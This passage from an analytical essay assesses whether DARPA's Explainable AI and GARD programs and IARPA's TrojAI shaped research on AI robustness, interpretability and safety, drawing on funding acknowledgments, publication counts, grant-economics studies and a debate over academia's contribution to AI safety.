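The table extends the comparison to 11 papers. They include *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which introduced stronger attacks for testing defenses, and the 2017 paper on adversarial training by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Another, by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang (2018), presented one of the first certified defenses against adversarial examples.

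| Paper | Defense funders | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues (2013) | None named | None named; four of the seven authors worked at Google or Facebook |
| Papernot and colleagues (2015) | Army | None named |
| Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), LIME | Navy, DARPA | Semiconductor industry |
| Carlini and Wagner (2016) | Air Force | Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco, Hewlett Foundation |
| *Reluplex* (2017) | None named | Federal Aviation Administration, Intel |
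| *Network Dissection* (2017) | Navy-funded fellowship | NSF, several companies |
| Madry and colleagues (2017) | None named | NSF, Google, Sloan Foundation |
| Raghunathan and colleagues (2018) | None named | Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute, Hertz Foundation, NSF |
| RISE (2018) | DARPA's Explainable AI program | None named |
| *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) | DARPA's Explainable AI program | Open Philanthropy |
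| Zou and colleagues (2023) | DARPA, Army | NSF |

Seven of the 11 papers had some defense funding, but only two credited one of the named programs, so defense money mattered more than the list of programs suggests. Much of it came through broad awards that let researchers move to a new topic as soon as it looked interesting, years before any call for proposals covered it.

The table also shows that the funding does not divide neatly into military and safety motives. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, both concerned about advanced AI, paid for a mathematical defense against adversarial examples before GARD existed, and an aviation regulator helped pay for *Reluplex*.

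Eleven famous papers are not a random sample, and a different selection could give a different count. Acknowledgments are also a poor guide to what a grant made possible. A professor with three grants may thank all three funders for a paper that needed only one of the grants, and a company's employees usually don't list their salaries as funding. In an extreme case, the 2023 paper on defenses against data poisoning listed GARD among nine sources of support. Splitting the credit equally would give GARD one ninth, but its true contribution could be anything from nothing to the whole paper.

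### What the programs cost

DARPA planned to pay the 11 Explainable AI teams a total of between $35 million and $88 million over four years. *Science* magazine put the program's cost at $70 million in 2017, which fits this range. GARD's cost was probably of a similar order, since the Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 alone. Both programs were small parts of DARPA's spending on AI. In 2018 the agency announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years that covered new and existing programs on many subjects.

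These were large sums by the standards of safety research. According to *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of grants and events, Open Philanthropy spent $43.2 million on technical safety in 2017, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. The remaining $13.2 million is less than the Explainable AI program would have spent in an average year, which was $17.5 million if its budget was $70 million.

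The same dataset suggests that funding is a weak predictor of research activity. Interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants, while funding for AI governance came before the publications. The interpretability figure is probably too high, because the $1 million total cannot include DARPA's Explainable AI program, which paid for some of this work. A clearer example is research on learning from human feedback, which grew from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 without a program like DARPA's, because companies needed the method for their chatbots.

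### What publication counts show

By 2021, CSET's map contained 6,154 papers in three groups about robustness and 5,004 in two groups about interpretability. The largest robustness group, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, while the group on testing and verification had 781. Academic incentives would produce roughly this imbalance without any government direction, because a graduate student with a public dataset and one graphics processor can publish a new attack, while verification is slow and mathematically demanding.

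Government influence is easier to see in the differences between regions. The United States published the most interpretability papers, with the EU a close second and China much further behind than it was in robustness. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prospect of a legal right to explanation sped up European research. If they are right, a law changed what universities studied without funding any research. Their suggestion is plausible but hard to test, because European universities might also have had more researchers interested in interpretability.

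CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has newer figures for articles in English from 2019 to 2024. The table combines figures from ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* and *AI safety*, the latter of which defines safety very broadly.

| | Adversarial machine learning | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| US articles | 6,064 | 11,829 |
| Change in US output | −9% | +66% |
| Chinese articles | 8,984 | 6,772 |
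| Change in Chinese output | +105% | +365% |
| US share of the most-cited articles | 26% | 30% |
| Chinese share of the most-cited articles | 32% | 16% |

American research on adversarial machine learning shrank during almost exactly the years when GARD and TrojAI ran, while Chinese research doubled. Of the ten institutions that published the most, nine are Chinese and one is in Singapore. The field's worldwide growth therefore did not depend on DARPA.

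The American programs may still have had an effect, since output might have fallen further without them. American researchers had a strong reason to leave the topic, as research on large language models grew by 886 percent over the same period, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. GARD may have kept some groups working on image models when they would otherwise have switched to language models. That work would count as additional research, though it would not necessarily be useful.

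The programs were also too small to show up in such counts. If GARD led to 200 papers, they would be about 3 percent of the American total. Even if none of them would have been written otherwise, other causes of growth or decline in the field could easily hide a change of that size. ETO breaks its figures down by country and institution but not by funder, so nobody can use them to separate funded work from the rest.

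Researchers can also adopt a funder's vocabulary without changing their work. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a search for research on "trustworthy AI" that used keywords from a NIST framework for managing AI risks. The search led to 18 groups of papers with 29,858 articles over five years. If a professor who has studied noisy images for a decade starts calling the subject "trustworthy perception" because agencies like the phrase, a keyword search would count the new papers as growth.

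Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety depend just as much on how safety is defined. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading conferences since 2019, under a much narrower definition centered on advanced AI. It found 2,328 safety papers, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

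Most of that growth came after 2022. The conferences accepted 48 safety papers that year, 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. The Explainable AI program had ended by then and GARD was finishing, so the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a much better explanation for the jump than either program.

### Evidence from other fields

A stronger test would compare researchers who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups should be otherwise similar. DARPA does not publish the proposals it rejects, so outsiders cannot make this comparison for GARD or the Explainable AI program. Economists have made it for medical research.

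Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) used reviewers' scores to study applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found that a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. They suggested that good researchers who are denied one grant usually find another. Leading machine learning groups may likewise be able to turn to Google or NSF if DARPA rejects their proposals.

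A funding program can change what researchers publish about as well as how much they publish. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers examined which scientists applied when NIH offered money for research on specific topics. Myers considered how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier work and how much money was on offer. Scientists mostly applied for topics close to their own, and even a slight change of topic required a substantial amount of money.

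This suggests DARPA mainly attracted groups already working in related areas. GARD's short deadline would have strengthened this effect. But Myers also found that targeted calls drew more productive scientists, which may have made up for the extra cost. A large DARPA contract might persuade a strong computer vision group to take robustness seriously when a small grant would not.

In a 2019 working paper, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied whether government research spending replaces private spending. They compared industries in wealthy countries over time, along with French companies, and used changes in defense research budgets, which often have military or political causes unrelated to an industry's prospects. They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 4.3 percent increase in privately funded research. If a government raised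 its spending in an industry from $100 million to $110 million, for example, companies that had been spending $300 million would add about $13 million.

Defense money may therefore attract other money instead of driving it away. IBM's work on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Google's contributions to GARD's tools fit this pattern, although both companies had their own reasons to work on robustness. The estimate is about companies, and universities could respond differently because professors can't expand their time as easily as companies can expand their budgets.

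How a call is written may also matter. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that small companies that won open Air Force competitions, where they proposed their own ideas, later innovated more than similar companies that narrowly lost. The Air Force's traditional awards for technologies it had specified had no such effect. GARD's call falls somewhere in between, because it was quite detailed but left the choice of defense to the researchers.

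### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a program funds 200 papers, and 60 percent of them would have appeared anyway. Then 80 papers are additional, and the program can have made the other 120 appear sooner at most. The 80 additional papers also took time that their authors would have spent on something else. If every four of them displaced one equally useful paper on another topic, the net gain is 60. In general,

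net additional papers = N × (1 − a) × (1 − d)

where *N* is the number of funded papers, *a* is the share that would have appeared anyway and *d* is the number of papers displaced for each additional one. The table shows how the answer changes for a program that costs $70 million. All the numbers are invented except the 93 percent, which is roughly what Jacob and Lefgren's estimate implies.

| Would have appeared anyway | Additional papers | Net, if *d* = 25% | Net, if *d* = 50% | Cost per net paper, if *d* = 25% |
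|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 120 | 90 | 60 | $0.8 million |
| 60% | 80 | 60 | 40 | $1.2 million |
| 80% | 40 | 30 | 20 | $2.3 million |
| 93% | 14 | 10 or 11 | 7 | $6.7 million |

Dividing the budget by 200 gives $350,000 per paper, less than half the most favorable figure in the last column.

Funding for robustness research can displace other work. A professor who writes ten papers a year with or without DARPA's money might use that money to switch five of them from medical imaging to adversarial patches. Robustness research would gain five papers, but the professor's total output would stay the same. Whether the public benefits depends on what the five medical imaging papers would have contained.

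Funding the 120 papers that would have appeared anyway can still have some value. If the program brought each forward by a year, other researchers could build on them a year earlier, which would help if the results applied to the next generation of models. A faster detector for trojans in the image classifiers of 2020 is less useful if developers have moved on to language models by the time anyone wants to use it.

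A count of papers also omits much of what the programs paid for, such as APRICOT's photographs of adversarial patches and TrojAI's 19,264 test models. These may have been more useful than most of the papers.

### How large is academia's contribution to AI safety?

Gavin Leech (2020) argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that the field is less neglected than it looks if universities do a lot of useful safety research for their own reasons. Estimates at the time often put the field at fewer than 100 people. These estimates mostly covered researchers linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, and left out academics who studied robustness or transparency for other reasons.

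Leech's model estimates the share of academic AI research that is relevant to the control of very advanced AI:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

*C* is the share of AI research about capabilities, and *CS* is the part of it that also helps make current systems safe. *S* is the share directly about the safety of current systems, and *SL* is the part of this short-term safety work that also helps with advanced AI. Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI, then valued their relevant work at a fifth of work aimed directly at the problem.

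Leech treats all the inputs as rough guesses. As an example with invented percentages, suppose *C* is 70 percent, *CS* and *S* are 5 percent each, and *SL* is 10 percent. The relevant share is then

(0.70 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.0085

Among 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 765 people. After the 80 percent discount, their work equals that of 153 dedicated researchers. A 2019 review of the field included about 110 researchers, so academia's contribution would be larger than theirs.

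The result depends heavily on *SL*, the overlap between making today's systems safe and making advanced AI safe. If *SL* is 1 percent instead of 10, the result falls from 153 researchers to about 15. Counting publications can't determine *SL*, because it depends on what advanced AI turns out to be like.

Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded the safety organization Redwood Research, thought there was about a 30 percent chance that Leech was roughly right. Shlegeris's main objection was that alignment probably requires focused attention, so people trying to do something else will seldom solve its central problems. Shlegeris estimated that the dedicated groups had produced about 70 percent of the value. In the example above, academics would then have contributed as much as 47 dedicated researchers, which implies a 94 percent discount.

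Shlegeris also noticed a tension in Leech's examples. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including adversarial training, but then named two ideas that the dedicated groups had produced in a single year and that seemed more significant. Leech replied that he had listed the nine from memory, not from a systematic review.

Another commenter pointed out that almost any cause looks less neglected if one counts neighboring research. Many people at universities study animals, for instance, but few would conclude that animal welfare gets enough attention. Another reply was that a growing field helps with a nearby problem at first, but less as its researchers spread into their own topics. Leech later accepted that the numbers were probably wrong but still thought the argument was sound.

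Leech's forecast that academia would do more of this work has been more accurate than the estimates. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* made a similar prediction. Five of the nine safety papers at the leading conferences in 2019 had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16 percent) in 2026. Most of the growth has come from people without such links.

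The topics these people study give Shlegeris's objection some support. Of the 2,328 conference papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability and 298 about adversarial robustness, but only 34 were about scheming and deception and nine about control. Many safety researchers publish work on scheming, deception and control outside conferences, so the true difference is smaller. Still, academics in this large field have mostly chosen topics they already knew how to study.

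Leech's argument is a reason for a government funder to value academic research, but the more useful work universities do on their own, the less a program adds by paying for it.

### Followers or builders?

The evidence on timing and growth suggests that the programs followed a field that was already growing, but their managers saw them as more influential. The Explainable AI program's leaders wrote that it had catalyzed research inside and outside the program. Reese and colleagues credit TrojAI with helping to turn trojans "from an academic curiosity into a recognized national security concern".

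Both groups were judging their own work, but TrojAI's claim is easier to believe because its topic was small. IARPA issued its call less than two years after *BadNets*, and CSET's map put backdoors in a group of just 967 papers, many of them about other attacks. GARD studied adversarial examples, which were already one of the most popular topics in machine learning.

DARPA's Explainable AI program did a lot to popularize the abbreviation XAI, which many researchers now use for the whole field. But the EU had adopted the GDPR in April 2016, four months before DARPA's call for proposals, and deep learning was spreading through industry at the same time. All three gave researchers a reason to work on explanations, so it is impossible to say how much of the field's growth was due to DARPA.

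The case for the programs is much stronger for work that universities find hard to do and that does little for an academic career. A professor has little reason to train thousands of models for other people's research, and could not easily act as a neutral judge of rival detectors, as NIST did. User studies with 12,700 participants are slow and expensive, and few university groups could have tested a taxiing system with Boeing without a program to bring them together. These projects probably account for more of the research that happened only because of the programs than the papers on new methods do.

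The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, however, began outside GARD. Fewer outside teams also entered the TrojAI competition than IARPA had hoped, which limited how much the testbed could change the field.

The programs also trained people, and this effect is the hardest to measure. David Bau, who leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, earlier worked on an Explainable AI contract. But he was studying the insides of neural networks before that contract began, and might well have had a similar career without it.

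AI Forge, by contrast, enters a field that is already active. Leading conferences had accepted 999 safety papers in 2026 before the last of the year's three took place, and AI companies employ large interpretability teams. Another year of funding for a popular topic like sparse autoencoders may add little. DARPA is more likely to prompt research that would not otherwise happen if it sets challenges that require what only governments and companies can provide, such as access to closed models or realistic tests of agents that handle secret files.
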